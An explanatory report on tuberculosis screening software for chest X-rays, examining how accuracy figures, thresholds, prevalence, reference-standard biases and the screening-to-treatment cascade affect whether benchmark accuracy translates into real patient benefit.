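# When benchmark accuracy fails to predict real-world benefit from deployed AI: the case of tuberculosis screening

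## How TB screening software works and what accuracy means

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for tuberculosis (TB) is software that reads a digital chest X-ray and scores how likely the person is to have TB. Health programmes use it mostly in poorer countries, where TB is common and specialists who can read X-rays are few. National TB programmes draw on guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO (2021) conditionally recommended, based on low-certainty evidence, that CAD may replace human readers for people aged 15 and older. The evidence came largely from accuracy studies, in which researchers ran the software on X-rays from people whose TB status they knew from laboratory tests, then compared its answers with those of human readers.

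Those studies end once the software has produced its result. A person with TB benefits only from what happens afterwards, above all from drug treatment they would otherwise have received later or never. Researchers have to measure separately whether high accuracy leads to that benefit. Similarly, developers of general-purpose AI systems report scores on capability benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), while the people who deploy these systems want to know whether they are useful and safe in practice. TB screening is a good case to study because there are few steps between the score and the benefit, and most of them can be measured.

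### Why so many cases go unfound

TB is a bacterial infection that spreads through the air. Its most common form, pulmonary TB, affects the lungs. *A New Front Line* (Sands, 2026) reports that about 20% of the world's population carry the bacterium without symptoms, a condition known as latent TB. Many of them never fall ill, but malnutrition, smoking, HIV or diabetes can weaken the immune system enough for the disease to become active. CAD is a tool for finding active disease in the lungs.

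Active TB is usually treatable. About 90% of people who started treatment for drug-susceptible TB in 2024 completed it successfully, according to the latest global WHO figures in *WHO report* (Smith, 2026). But health services struggle to reach everyone who has the disease. An estimated 10.6 million people developed TB in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million new cases, or 79% of the estimated total, leaving a gap of about 2.2 million. Some of the people in that gap were diagnosed but not reported to the authorities. Sands, who heads the Global Fund, a large international funder of TB programmes, writes that almost 2.5 million people a year are "never diagnosed", though that figure may well include some of these unreported cases.

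Programmes miss some TB cases because they have long looked for the disease by asking about symptoms such as fever, night sweats or weight loss. MSH's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Screening for TB Case Finding* (2026), a field report from Ethiopia, calls this kind of screening essential but notes that it systematically misses people without symptoms. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article by staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), reports that more than 60% of the people with confirmed TB in a screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, reported no symptoms. Cases are also missed because of cost. Smith cites national surveys in which, on average, 47% of affected households faced costs above a fifth of their annual income, and WHO regards such costs as a major barrier to diagnosis.

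An X-ray can show TB in the lungs before the person feels ill, but somebody has to read it. Radiologists need years of training, and thirty countries, many of them poor, have 88% of the world's TB cases. According to WHO's screening guideline, a lack of trained readers limits the use of chest X-rays in many settings, and general practitioners with no specific training in radiology often do the reading. Readers also disagree with one another, and with themselves when they see the same image twice. Screening makes the shortage worse because most of the images are of people without TB. The Tondo project screened about 100 people a day and found TB in roughly five of them.

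### From X-ray to treatment

In the Tondo project, a team takes a digital chest X-ray of each participant aged 15 or over. Programmes elsewhere often use ultraportable machines, which run on batteries and can be carried by hand. Staff can take these to villages with no hospital nearby, but the images are poorer and it is harder to position the patient.

The image then goes to the CAD software. Scott (2025) describes the method as deep neural networks, programs with a very large number of internal settings. Developers adjust these settings using example images until the output separates abnormal lungs from normal ones. The output is a single score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product. A score of 60 out of 100 doesn't mean a 60% chance of TB, and Min and colleagues point out that scores differ between manufacturers and even between versions of the same product.

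The programme picks a threshold for the score. People who score above it go on to a confirmatory test, and the others go home, or back to the doctor if they came with a complaint. Those being tested cough up sputum, and staff put the sample into a cartridge for Xpert, a molecular test that detects the bacterium's DNA. According to WHO's online guide *Tuberculosis*, automated tests of this type don't require highly skilled staff or a dedicated molecular laboratory. They also detect resistance to rifampicin, the most effective of the standard drugs. WHO recently updated its recommendation on these tests in light of evidence on tongue swabs, which are easier to collect than sputum.

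A positive Xpert result should lead to treatment. WHO says people who screen positive need confirmatory testing before they start TB drugs, though clinicians sometimes start treatment on their own judgement, without a positive laboratory test (empirical treatment). Programmes lose people at each of these steps.

The team in Tondo was screening, since it looked for TB among people who had not sought care. The hospital in Batangafo, in the north of the Central African Republic, uses the same brand of software for triage. MSF's *Use of AI to Support TB Diagnosis in Batangafo, CAR* describes how a doctor there orders an X-ray only after noticing suspicious signs in a patient who has come to the hospital. WHO's guideline separates the two uses for good reasons. Fewer than 5% of people in a typical screening population have TB, compared with 10–20% in triage. Screening also finds earlier disease,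 which may look different on an X-ray, so a threshold that works for triage may not work for screening. Missing a case is also morally different when the patient came asking for help.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. For CAD, this standard is usually microbiological, meaning that a laboratory found the TB bacterium in a sample from the patient. Someone who is ill with TB but whose sputum shows no bacteria therefore counts as healthy, and if the software flags them, the result counts as an error.

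Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more cases but also sends more healthy people for a sputum test. A threshold of zero flags everyone, which gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

This is why a single accuracy figure for a CAD product means little without the threshold used to produce it. For WHO's review, the evaluators set each product to the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity and measured the resulting specificity. A screening programme in the field tends to choose its threshold by starting with how many sputum tests it can manage.

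*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a screening project in Tondo adjusted its threshold. The team started at 25 because the software would then refer 35% of people, the same share as the on-site radiologists had. Within two weeks referrals reached 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the software was referring 32.6% of people, and the yield, the share of people screened who had a positive Xpert result, was 4.9%. The team then raised the threshold to 32, after which referrals fell below 25% and the yield fell to 4.2%. Over the year the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

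That last change reduced referrals by more than 760 per 10,000 people and was accompanied by about 70 fewer confirmed cases. The higher threshold may have missed those 70 cases, but we can't tell from these figures because different people were screened before and after the change. In general, a programme that tests only the people it flags cannot measure its own sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the others had TB. Accuracy studies avoid this problem by also applying the reference standard to people with low scores, which is a real advantage over field data.

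Many studies also report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with TB scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. (The curve plots sensitivity against the share of people without TB who are flagged, at every threshold.) An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that everyone with TB scores higher than everyone without it. The AUC is useful for comparing products that use different scales, but it doesn't help a health programme choose a threshold. Two products with the same AUC can also perform quite differently at the high sensitivity that screening programmes want.

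### The same software in different populations

A health worker holding a positive result wants to know something else again: how likely it is that this person has TB. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have TB to begin with:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

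Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a programme uses it on 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | People with TB | Flagged, with TB | Flagged, without TB | All flagged | PPV | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 2,985 | 3,030 | 1.5% | 5 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 2,850 | 3,300 | 14% | 50 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 2,550 | 3,900 | 35% | 150 |

At 0.5% prevalence, 45 of the 3,030 flagged people have TB, so the programme runs about 67 sputum tests for each case it finds. At 15% prevalence, with the same software, threshold and AUC, it runs about three.

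The 15% row is realistic for ordinary triage. The 0.5% row is roughly comparable to the Central African Republic. MSF's *Far from Bangui, AI helps screen for tuberculosis* (2026) reports a WHO estimate that 540 in every 100,000 people there develop TB each year. That estimate counts new cases in a year rather than people ill at one moment, but the two numbers are probably of the same order here. The 5% row is close to the results in Tondo, where the team used a threshold of 28, referred 32.6% of people and confirmed TB in 4.9%. These results don't prove that the software had 90% sensitivity there, since other combinations of values would fit them as well.

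At low prevalence, the number of people flagged depends mostly on specificity. Raising specificity from 70% to 90% in the 0.5% row would cut that number from 3,030 to 1,040. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would find five more cases. The overall share of correct answers, which is what people often mean by "accuracy", is nearly useless here because a program that cleared everybody would be correct for about 99.5% of people while finding no TB. The software in the example is correct for only about 70%.

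Low prevalence also makes a positive result from the confirmatory test less reliable. Suppose Xpert gave a false positive in 1 of every 100 people without TB, a rate chosen only for illustration. In the 0.5% row, there would be about 30 false positives and at most 45 true positives, so 40% or more of the people starting treatment would not have TB. In the 15% row, about 2% of them would not have it.

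This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which is optimistic. If people in a screening population have earlier disease that is harder to see, as WHO's guideline suggests, sensitivity at a given threshold will probably also be lower.

### How widely programmes use it

CAD is well past the pilot stage. The Global Fund's *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (2025) puts the fund's spending on AI-enabled TB screening at over US$193 million between 2021 and 2025, in more than 20 countries. By March 2026, Sands put the number of countries at over 22. These figures come from one funder and don't show how many people were screened.

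Min and colleagues counted more than 20 CAD products on the market in early 2025. WHO approved six of them that June, in a notice that EATG, a European patient organisation, reprinted as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Min and colleagues report that an ultraportable X-ray machine with accessories, CAD software and a three-year warranty extension costs up to $100,000. At that price, the Global Fund's $193 million would buy about 1,900 sets. This is only a rough guide to scale, because many sets cost less and some of the money will have gone on other things.

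Counting purchases also overstates how much CAD is used. The MSF team has seen systems left unused or used incorrectly because nobody had supplied protocols or follow-up support. The team reports that many users don't know they can change the threshold and may keep the one the manufacturer suggests.

### Levels of evidence for a test

Doctors faced the question of what accuracy is worth long before CAD existed. The standard framework comes from Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, who arranged the evidence for an imaging test in six levels. Applied to CAD, they run roughly as follows:

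1. Technical quality: the machine produces a clear image of the lungs.
2. Diagnostic accuracy: the score separates people with TB from people without it.
3. Changed diagnosis: the result alters what the clinician believes is wrong with the patient.
4. Changed treatment: people with TB start drugs whom the clinic would otherwise have sent home, or they start sooner.
5. Patient outcome: fewer people die, or they recover faster or more fully.
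6. Value to society: the gain is worth what it costs.

Fryback and Thornbury call success at each lower level "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. In TB screening, for example, a clinician who already suspects the disease may order an Xpert test whatever the software's score, in which case an accurate score changes nothing. Even when a score changes the clinician's mind, it achieves little if the patient can't produce sputum or the clinic has run out of test cartridges.

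First10EM's *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, a guide for doctors, warns that better detection need not mean better outcomes, because a more sensitive test may be detecting a new spectrum of disease. People whose TB is found by door-to-door screening are on average less ill than people who walk into a hospital with a fever. Early treatment may greatly benefit them and the people they would have infected. But some of these patients would have reached a clinic a few weeks later anyway, and for them screening led to an earlier diagnosis without necessarily changing how the illness ended.

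Whether high accuracy is necessary for benefit depends on the alternative. Software that is no more accurate than a radiologist offers little to a hospital that employs one. In a district with no reader, the alternative to CAD is often no X-ray screening, so even mediocre software might save lives. Accuracy studies mostly compare CAD with human readers, so they can understate its value in the places that need it most. They can also overstate its value where treatment is out of reach.

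Cost is the last level of the hierarchy, but TB programmes have to consider it early. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that total funding for TB prevention, diagnosis and treatment was $6.6 billion in 2025, 30% of the annual target for 2027. Spending on X-ray machines and software competes with spending on the Xpert cartridges and drugs needed to diagnose and treat people whose X-rays are flagged.

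## What the accuracy studies found and why results vary between settings

### The evidence behind the 2021 recommendation

The expert panel that advised WHO on its 2021 recommendation reviewed three CAD products: CAD4TB version 6, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR version 2. No other product had a CE mark, which shows conformity with European product standards, by January 2020. The panel wanted evaluations on X-rays that developers could not have used to build or tune their software, and a search found three such evaluations. Panel members saw the results without the brand names.

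The evaluators compared each product's specificity, at about 90% sensitivity, with that of human readers in the same studies. Methodological problems ruled out combining the results into one estimate, so the panel used ranges.

| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | CAD | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | CAD | 90–91% | 25–79% |
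| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The panel concluded from the large overlap between the ranges that there was little difference between software and human readers. Overlap is fairly weak evidence for that, because a product could do slightly worse than the readers in every evaluation and still have a range that overlaps theirs. The width of the ranges matters more for a health programme. Among 10,000 people of whom 500 have TB, a specificity of 66% means about 3,200 sputum tests on people without the disease, while 23% means about 7,300.

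None of the screening results met the 70% specificity target that WHO set in 2014 alongside a target of 90% sensitivity. The human readers also missed it, and the panel compared the software with them rather than with the target. Some members thought this comparison was, if anything, unfair to the software, because general practitioners read the images in many clinics and may be less skilled than the readers in the studies. But the panel had no data on how well the software detects other lung diseases, which a human reader might notice on the same image. The recommendation was conditional, which left programmes free to decide whether to use the software.

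### Comparisons of products since then

In 2021, Qin and colleagues published an early comparison of five software products used for triage in Bangladesh. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* among several studies in which software was as accurate as human readers. The 2021 comparison is now mostly of historical interest because developers keep releasing new versions.

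A wider study from the same year, *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021), compared 12 products with two doctors on the X-rays of 1,032 people from a mobile screening campaign in Viet Nam, 133 of whom had a positive Xpert result. Three products (qXR, CAD4TB and Lunit) had an AUC of 0.82. The weakest had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

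The researchers then adjusted each product's threshold until its sensitivity matched a doctor's. The more experienced doctor flagged 95.5% of the people with TB and cleared 42.2% of the others. At that sensitivity, six products had about the same specificity as the doctor, with the best at 48.7%, and the other six had significantly lower specificity, down to 6.3%. The less experienced doctor had 82.0% sensitivity and 57.1% specificity. At that sensitivity, three products did significantly better, each clearing 65–66% of people without TB. Whether software matches human readers therefore depends a good deal on which reader it is compared with.

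AUC alone would have been a poor guide to some of these products. OXIPIT's software had a lower AUC than InferVision's (0.73 against 0.76), but when both were set to match the experienced doctor's sensitivity, OXIPIT's cleared 40.8% of people without TB and InferVision's cleared 26.5%.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results guarantees the intended sensitivity in that dataset, but doesn't show whether a clinic would get the same sensitivity. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, fixed their thresholds beforehand, using a pilot group of 493 patients. At three clinics in Lusaka, Zambia, they then enrolled adults who had TB symptoms, lived with a TB patient or had just been diagnosed with HIV. Of the 1,827 people with a clear result from the reference standard, 192 had TB.

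At the threshold meant for high sensitivity, the software flagged 87% of people with TB and cleared 70% of the others. Ten radiologists in India who read the same images averaged 76% and 82%, so they missed more cases but flagged fewer people without TB. At a second preset threshold, the software's figures were 78% and 82%, almost the same as the radiologists'. The study was well designed, but most of its authors worked at Google, which made the software. The clinics' staff did not see the scores during the visit, so the study couldn't measure any effect on care.

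Results in community screening have been worse. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) combined data from five South African studies that had looked for TB in communities, and compared CAD4TB scores for 501 people with TB and 938 without it. At 90% sensitivity, specificity was only 44.9%. The software still did slightly better than an expert reader who flagged any abnormality. At the reader's sensitivity of about 85%, the software cleared 54.1% of people without TB, while the reader cleared 49.8%.

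Scott and colleagues also modelled what this accuracy would mean for 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB. On a scale of 0 to 100, a threshold of 5 gave 90% sensitivity, while a commonly used threshold of 50 gave 62%.

| Strategy | Xpert tests | Cases found | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpert for everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $4,698 |
| CAD first, threshold 5 | 5,545 | 59 | $3,745 |
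| CAD first, threshold 50 | 1,082 | 40 | $2,207 |

The high threshold costs the least per case but finds the fewest cases. The model leaves out the people whom undetected patients infect, which probably makes this threshold look better than it is.

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested seven products on the X-rays of 3,901 outpatients who had been coughing for at least two weeks. The patients were in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR also reached 70%.

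| Study | People X-rayed | Products | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codlin and colleagues | Community screening, Viet Nam | 12 | 95.5% | 6–49% |
| Kazemzadeh and colleagues | Clinic patients, Zambia | 1 | 87% | 70% |
| Scott and colleagues | Community screening, South Africa | 1 | 90% | 45% |
| Worodria and colleagues | Outpatients with a cough, seven countries | 7 | 90% | 31–74% |

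Differences between products explain only part of this spread, because results for a single product, CAD4TB, also varied between settings. At the same sensitivity, it correctly ruled out TB in 73.5% of the coughing outpatients without the disease but only 44.9% of those without it in the South African community sample.

### The 2025 approvals and the new target

By 2024 WHO's list of three products was out of date. According to the WHO notice that EATG reprinted, WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for an independent evaluation. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) assessed the products on its own validation platform, and a WHO advisory group considered the results in January 2025. Six products met the performance standards for people aged 15 and older. *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the original three plus DrAid,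 Genki and InferRead DR Chest. WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), reports results separately for community screening and health facilities.

A central assessment makes products easier to compare than separate studies do, and it means each country doesn't have to run its own. But this one again measured accuracy, not benefit to patients.

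That August WHO also replaced its 2014 targets with *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which tells developers what a useful test would have to achieve. The modelling behind these targets started from two requirements. Screening and confirmatory testing together should find at least 60% of the TB cases in the population, and at least 5% of the people sent for a confirmatory test should have TB. The 5% figure reflects how common TB was in the groups in which researchers have evaluated confirmatory tests, so a programme that stays above it can interpret a positive result in the usual way.

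The second requirement is hard to meet when TB is rare. If $t$ is the required share of flagged people who have TB, the formula for positive predictive value gives

$$\text{specificity} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} \times (1 - t)}{t \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

If $t$ is 5% and sensitivity is 90%, specificity has to be about 83% when 1% of people have TB, and about 96% when 0.25% do. A test that just met the 2014 target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would fall short even at 1% prevalence, because only about 3% of the people it flagged would have TB.

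WHO's minimum for a one-step screening test is now 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The document also describes two alternatives. One is a sensitive test followed by a second screening test, such as an X-ray, before anyone gets a confirmatory test. The other is a cheap, highly specific test that finds only about 60% of cases, for places that existing tools don't reach. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no test in the model met the requirements, whether in one step or two.

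None of the products in the multi-country comparison reached 80% specificity at 90% sensitivity. *Bridging the analog divide* reports 89% for Genki, but the study's design probably accounts for much of that figure, as explained below.

### How patients affect accuracy

WHO noted in its 2021 guideline that the same product at the same threshold had substantially different accuracy in different places. CAD4TB version 7, for example, needed a threshold of 5 to reach 90% sensitivity in Scott and colleagues' South African data, but reached 95.5% at a threshold of 46.7 in Codlin and colleagues' Vietnamese data. A South African programme that used the Vietnamese threshold would miss more than a third of its cases. WHO therefore advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally, and both the Manila project and TB TRIAGE+, a trial of community screening, reset theirs after they had started.

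TB becomes easier to see on an X-ray as it advances. Macpherson and colleagues followed 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had rifampicin-resistant TB. The median CAD4TB score was 75 among people with TB that a routine sputum test detected, and 57 among those with TB that only more intensive sputum testing detected. It was 12 among those who developed TB later and 8 among those who never did. The first two groups had only 7 and 16 people, but scores were higher at more advanced stages, as expected.

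Scott and colleagues found a similar difference, with an AUC of 0.85 in people with symptoms and 0.79 in people without them. Codlin and colleagues reported no significant difference by symptoms for any of their seven best products, but they had only 29 TB cases without symptoms. For qXR, the AUC was 0.83 with symptoms and 0.78 without, about the same gap as in South Africa. I expect a larger sample would have made this difference significant.

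This is a problem for screening, whose main purpose is to find people who don't feel ill. But the people most likely to infect others may be easier to find. Scott and colleagues identified 44 patients who were probably infectious, and the software flagged all of them at a threshold of 5. Their definition of "probably infectious" included cavities visible on the X-ray, so the result is partly circular.

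**Past TB.** TB can leave visible scars after recovery, and software may give these a high score. A third of the people in Codlin and colleagues' sample had had TB before. Among them the AUC for qXR was 0.73, compared with 0.86 among everyone else, and six of the seven best products showed a significant drop. The drop in Lusaka was the same size, from 0.89 to 0.76. Some of these drops may come from the confirmatory test, since Xpert can give a false positive many months after successful treatment. Codlin and colleagues suggest that people with past TB may need a different threshold.

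TB in people with HIV often looks unusual on an X-ray or doesn't show at all. In Lusaka, where more than a third of the participants had HIV, the software had 82% sensitivity and 65% specificity in people with HIV, compared with 90% and 72% in people without it. The radiologists' average sensitivity fell further, from 83% in people without HIV to 66% in people with it. A clinic with many HIV-positive patients should therefore expect CAD to be less accurate than the overall figures suggest, but might still gain more from it than other clinics would.

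Accuracy varied with age. Scott and colleagues found an AUC of 0.76 in people over 55 and 0.85 in younger people. In Lusaka, the AUC was 0.81 for people aged 40 to 65 and close to 0.90 for other age groups. Part of the difference reflects past TB and HIV, which were more common among older participants. The difference shrank when Kazemzadeh and colleagues looked only at people with neither. Age may also help explain the modest AUCs in Viet Nam, where 72% of the sample was 55 or older.

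Local calibration reduces only some of this variation. Worodria and colleagues found that thresholds tailored to each population reduced the differences between countries and groups, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and people with past TB. That makes sense, because no threshold can fully separate people with TB from people without it if their scores overlap.

### X-ray equipment and software versions

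Codlin and colleagues' 2021 comparison used X-rays from two machines. DeepTek's software had an AUC of 0.81 on X-rays from one machine and 0.72 on those from the other, and OXIPIT's had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.65. The difference may not be due to the machines, because they were used on different groups of people. In one group 104 of 539 people had TB, and in the other 29 of 493 did.

*Bridging the analog divide* isolates the effect of the image much better. Many clinics still print X-rays on film, so the researchers ran Genki on digital X-rays of 1,466 adults and on phone photographs of the same X-rays printed on film. At 91.4% sensitivity, specificity was 89.3% with the digital files and 81.1% with the photographs, a difference of about 80 extra sputum tests for every 1,000 people without TB. The team took the photographs in a dark room with a light box and a tripod, and a busy clinic would probably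 get worse images.

Software versions are harder to study because they change so often. WHO's panel reviewed CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2 for its 2021 guideline, and by the end of that year Codlin and colleagues had published results for CAD4TB version 7 and qXR version 3. Because scores differ between versions, Scott and colleagues advise programmes to recheck their threshold after every update. Accuracy studies take years to run and publish, so frequent updates also limit how long their results stay relevant.

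### When the reference standard misses cases

The household study in Khayelitsha shows how often someone with an apparent false positive can turn out to have TB. Macpherson and colleagues asked everyone for an ordinary sputum sample, which only 60% could produce. They then collected two or three more samples after participants had inhaled a salt-water mist, which helps bring up sputum. They grew bacteria from the samples as well as running Xpert. Xpert on the ordinary sample found only 7 of the 23 cases found by all the testing together. Over a median of 4.6 years of follow-up, another 38 people developed TB.

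Lunit's software flagged 85 of the 483 people at the manufacturer's threshold. The study's percentages imply the following breakdown:

| What happened to the 85 flagged people | Number | Cumulative share with TB |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sputum test found TB | 6 | 7% |
| Only the extra testing found TB | 14 | 24% |
| Developed TB during follow-up | 12 | 38% |
| No TB diagnosis | 53 | – |

The same software at the same threshold had a positive predictive value of 7%, 24% or 38%, depending on how thoroughly the researchers tested for TB and how long they followed people up. Across the three products in the study, 30–35% of the people who scored above the threshold but tested negative on the routine test later received a TB diagnosis. Nearly all the remaining flagged people had previously had TB.

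The 24% figure is safer because someone who fell ill two years after the X-ray may not have had the disease when the software flagged them. Of the 32 later laboratory-confirmed cases, 22 did not involve rifampicin-resistant TB, so those 22 people probably caught it from someone other than the patient they lived with, possibly after the X-ray. The AUC for predicting later illness was only 0.60 to 0.65, which also suggests that the software mostly detects existing disease. The people studied had unusually high exposure to TB, so the share of hidden cases would probably be lower in an ordinary community.

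A weak reference standard can also make software look more sensitive than it is, because the cases the standard misses tend to be less obvious. qXR's sensitivity was about 71% when the researchers counted only the cases that the routine test had found, and 57% when they counted all 23 cases. The sensitivity of Lunit's software hardly changed.

### When only some people get the confirmatory test

Testing everyone's sputum is expensive, so researchers often use data from programmes that took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. They can then leave the untested people out of the analysis or count them as free of TB. Either choice biases the results, a problem known as verification bias.

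Imagine a radiologist screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB. The radiologist flags 80 of the people with TB and 3,000 of those without it, and only these 3,080 give sputum. Researchers later run a CAD product on all the X-rays. Among the tested people, it flags 76 of the 80 with TB and 1,500 of the 3,000 without it. Among the untested people, it flags 4 of the 20 whose TB the radiologist missed and 300 of the 6,900 without TB. If the sputum test makes no mistakes, the results are as follows.

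| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 82% |
| Leave out untested people | 95% | 50% |
| Count untested people as free of TB | 95% | 82% |

Both methods overstate sensitivity because neither counts the TB cases that the radiologist missed. Leaving out untested people also greatly understates specificity, because it keeps only the people whose X-rays were hardest to clear of TB.

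Much of the published evidence has this second problem. Codlin and colleagues noted in 2026 that most evaluations, including Qin and colleagues' in Bangladesh and their own from 2021, covered only people who had a sputum test. Scott and colleagues drew their 938 people without TB from participants who tested negative on both Xpert and culture, and an expert reader saw some abnormality in half of these people's X-rays. Specificity would therefore probably be higher in a whole community than the 44.9% found in that study.

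In *Bridging the analog divide*, an on-site radiologist and the qXR software both read each X-ray, and anyone flagged by either had an Xpert test. The researchers counted everyone else as free of TB. Genki's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for an earlier version in the 2021 study, which the same group ran in the same country.

Better software may explain some of this, but the human readers also did better in the later study. In the 2026 study, ten doctors averaged 79.0% sensitivity and 84.8% specificity. In the 2021 study, the less experienced doctor had a similar sensitivity (82.0%) but a specificity of only 57.1%. They were different doctors, but it seems unlikely that doctors in Viet Nam became that much better in a few years. The change in who counted as free of TB more plausibly explains most of the gap.

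Codlin and colleagues argue that their 2026 sample better represents the people a programme screens. They are probably right about specificity, but their sensitivity figure is less convincing. All 58 people with TB in the sample had an X-ray that the radiologist or qXR had already flagged, so a person with TB and a normal-looking X-ray could not count as a miss.

WHO's 2021 guideline contains a similar contrast in the specificity of human readers. Pooled specificity was 89% in one set of studies, where readers flagged any abnormality on an X-ray, but specificity was 14–63% in the evaluations of CAD for screening. The first set includes several national surveys, which usually take sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray and treat the rest as healthy. This practice probably accounts for much of the difference.

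### A benchmark result that didn't transfer

Specificity depends on which other conditions, if any, people without TB have. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested this directly by running four vision-language models, three medical and one general, on 12,200 X-rays from four public datasets. Vision-language models learn from pairs of images and text, and they can score an X-ray by how well it fits a description such as "a chest x-ray showing pulmonary tuberculosis", without training on that specific task.

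They set a threshold for each model on the training part of a dataset called TBX11K, so that the model would flag 95% of the TB images. They then applied the threshold unchanged elsewhere. For CheXficient, a model specialised in chest X-rays, the results were:

| Dataset | Images without TB | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | 80, all normal | 96.6% | 86.3% |
| TBX11K validation | 1,600, half healthy and half with other illnesses | 93.0% | 15.9% |

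If 5% of people had TB, about 27% of those flagged would have the disease at the accuracy in the first row. At the accuracy in the second row, only 5.5% would, so a health worker would learn almost nothing from a positive result. The researchers had set the threshold on the dataset that gave the lower figure, so that figure isn't low simply because the threshold was set on other images.

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the mix of people without TB in the test. Akhtar and colleagues compared the same 200 TB images first with images from 800 healthy people and then with images from 800 people who had other illnesses. The AUC fell for all four models, including from 0.95 to 0.65 for MedSigLIP, another of the medical models. On a Vietnamese dataset, MedSigLIP's AUC was 0.92 when TB images were compared with X-rays that showed nothing wrong, but 0.33 when they were compared with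 X-rays of people who had pneumonia. An AUC of 0.33 means that the model usually gave the pneumonia image a higher TB score than the TB image. The model may be responding largely to signs of illness in general, although these results aren't enough to confirm that.

These are research models rather than the products WHO approved, and not all of the datasets' TB labels are based on laboratory tests. Conventional training on TB images did not solve the problem either. An ordinary image classifier trained on TBX11K reached an AUC of 0.999 on held-out images from the same dataset, but 0.63 on both Montgomery and Shenzhen, a Chinese dataset. The researchers then removed all possible duplicates across the datasets and retrained the classifier. Its AUC was still 0.999 on TBX11K, and rose only to 0.68 on Montgomery and 0.73 on Shenzhen.

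## What happens between a flagged X-ray and treatment

Programmes lose people with TB at each step between the invitation to an X-ray and the start of treatment, and some of those who do start would have done so soon anyway. If each step keeps a certain share of the people who reached it, the shares multiply:

$$\text{extra people treated} = N \times p \times a \times s \times c \times x \times t \times u$$

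Here $N$ is the number of people invited and $p$ is the share of them who have TB. The table defines the other symbols and gives an illustrative example with 10,000 people and a prevalence of 0.5%.

| Step | Share who pass it | People with TB remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Invited ($N \times p$) | – | 50 |
| Attend the X-ray ($a$) | 0.64 | 32.0 |
| Score above the CAD threshold ($s$) | 0.90 | 28.8 |
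| Provide sputum ($c$) | 0.92 | 26.5 |
| Test positive on Xpert ($x$) | 0.85 | 22.5 |
| Start treatment ($t$) | 0.90 | 20.3 |
| Would not have been treated in time anyway ($u$) | 0.50 | 10.1 |

Of the 50 people with TB, about 10 get treatment they would otherwise have missed. The attendance and treatment shares are close to those in TB TRIAGE+, a trial described below, and the sputum share is close to that of a programme in Delhi. The Xpert figure is an assumption and is probably too high for community screening. In Scott and colleagues' South African model, testing everyone with Xpert found only 65 of 100 cases, and using 0.65 here would reduce the result to about 8 people. The last figure, 0.50, is a guess because none of the programmes in this section measured it.

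Perfect software would add only about one person to the 10. Raising attendance from 64% to 80% would add two or three. The result depends most on the guess for $u$, ranging from 4 people if $u$ is 0.2 to 16 if it is 0.8.

The figure of 10 people compares the whole programme with no programme, and only part of that benefit is due to the software. If a radiologist with 85% sensitivity read the X-rays instead, the figure would be 9.6. Where no radiologist is available, much more of the benefit is due to the software. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Adamawa State in Nigeria, which had two certified radiologists in the public sector for about 4.5 million people.

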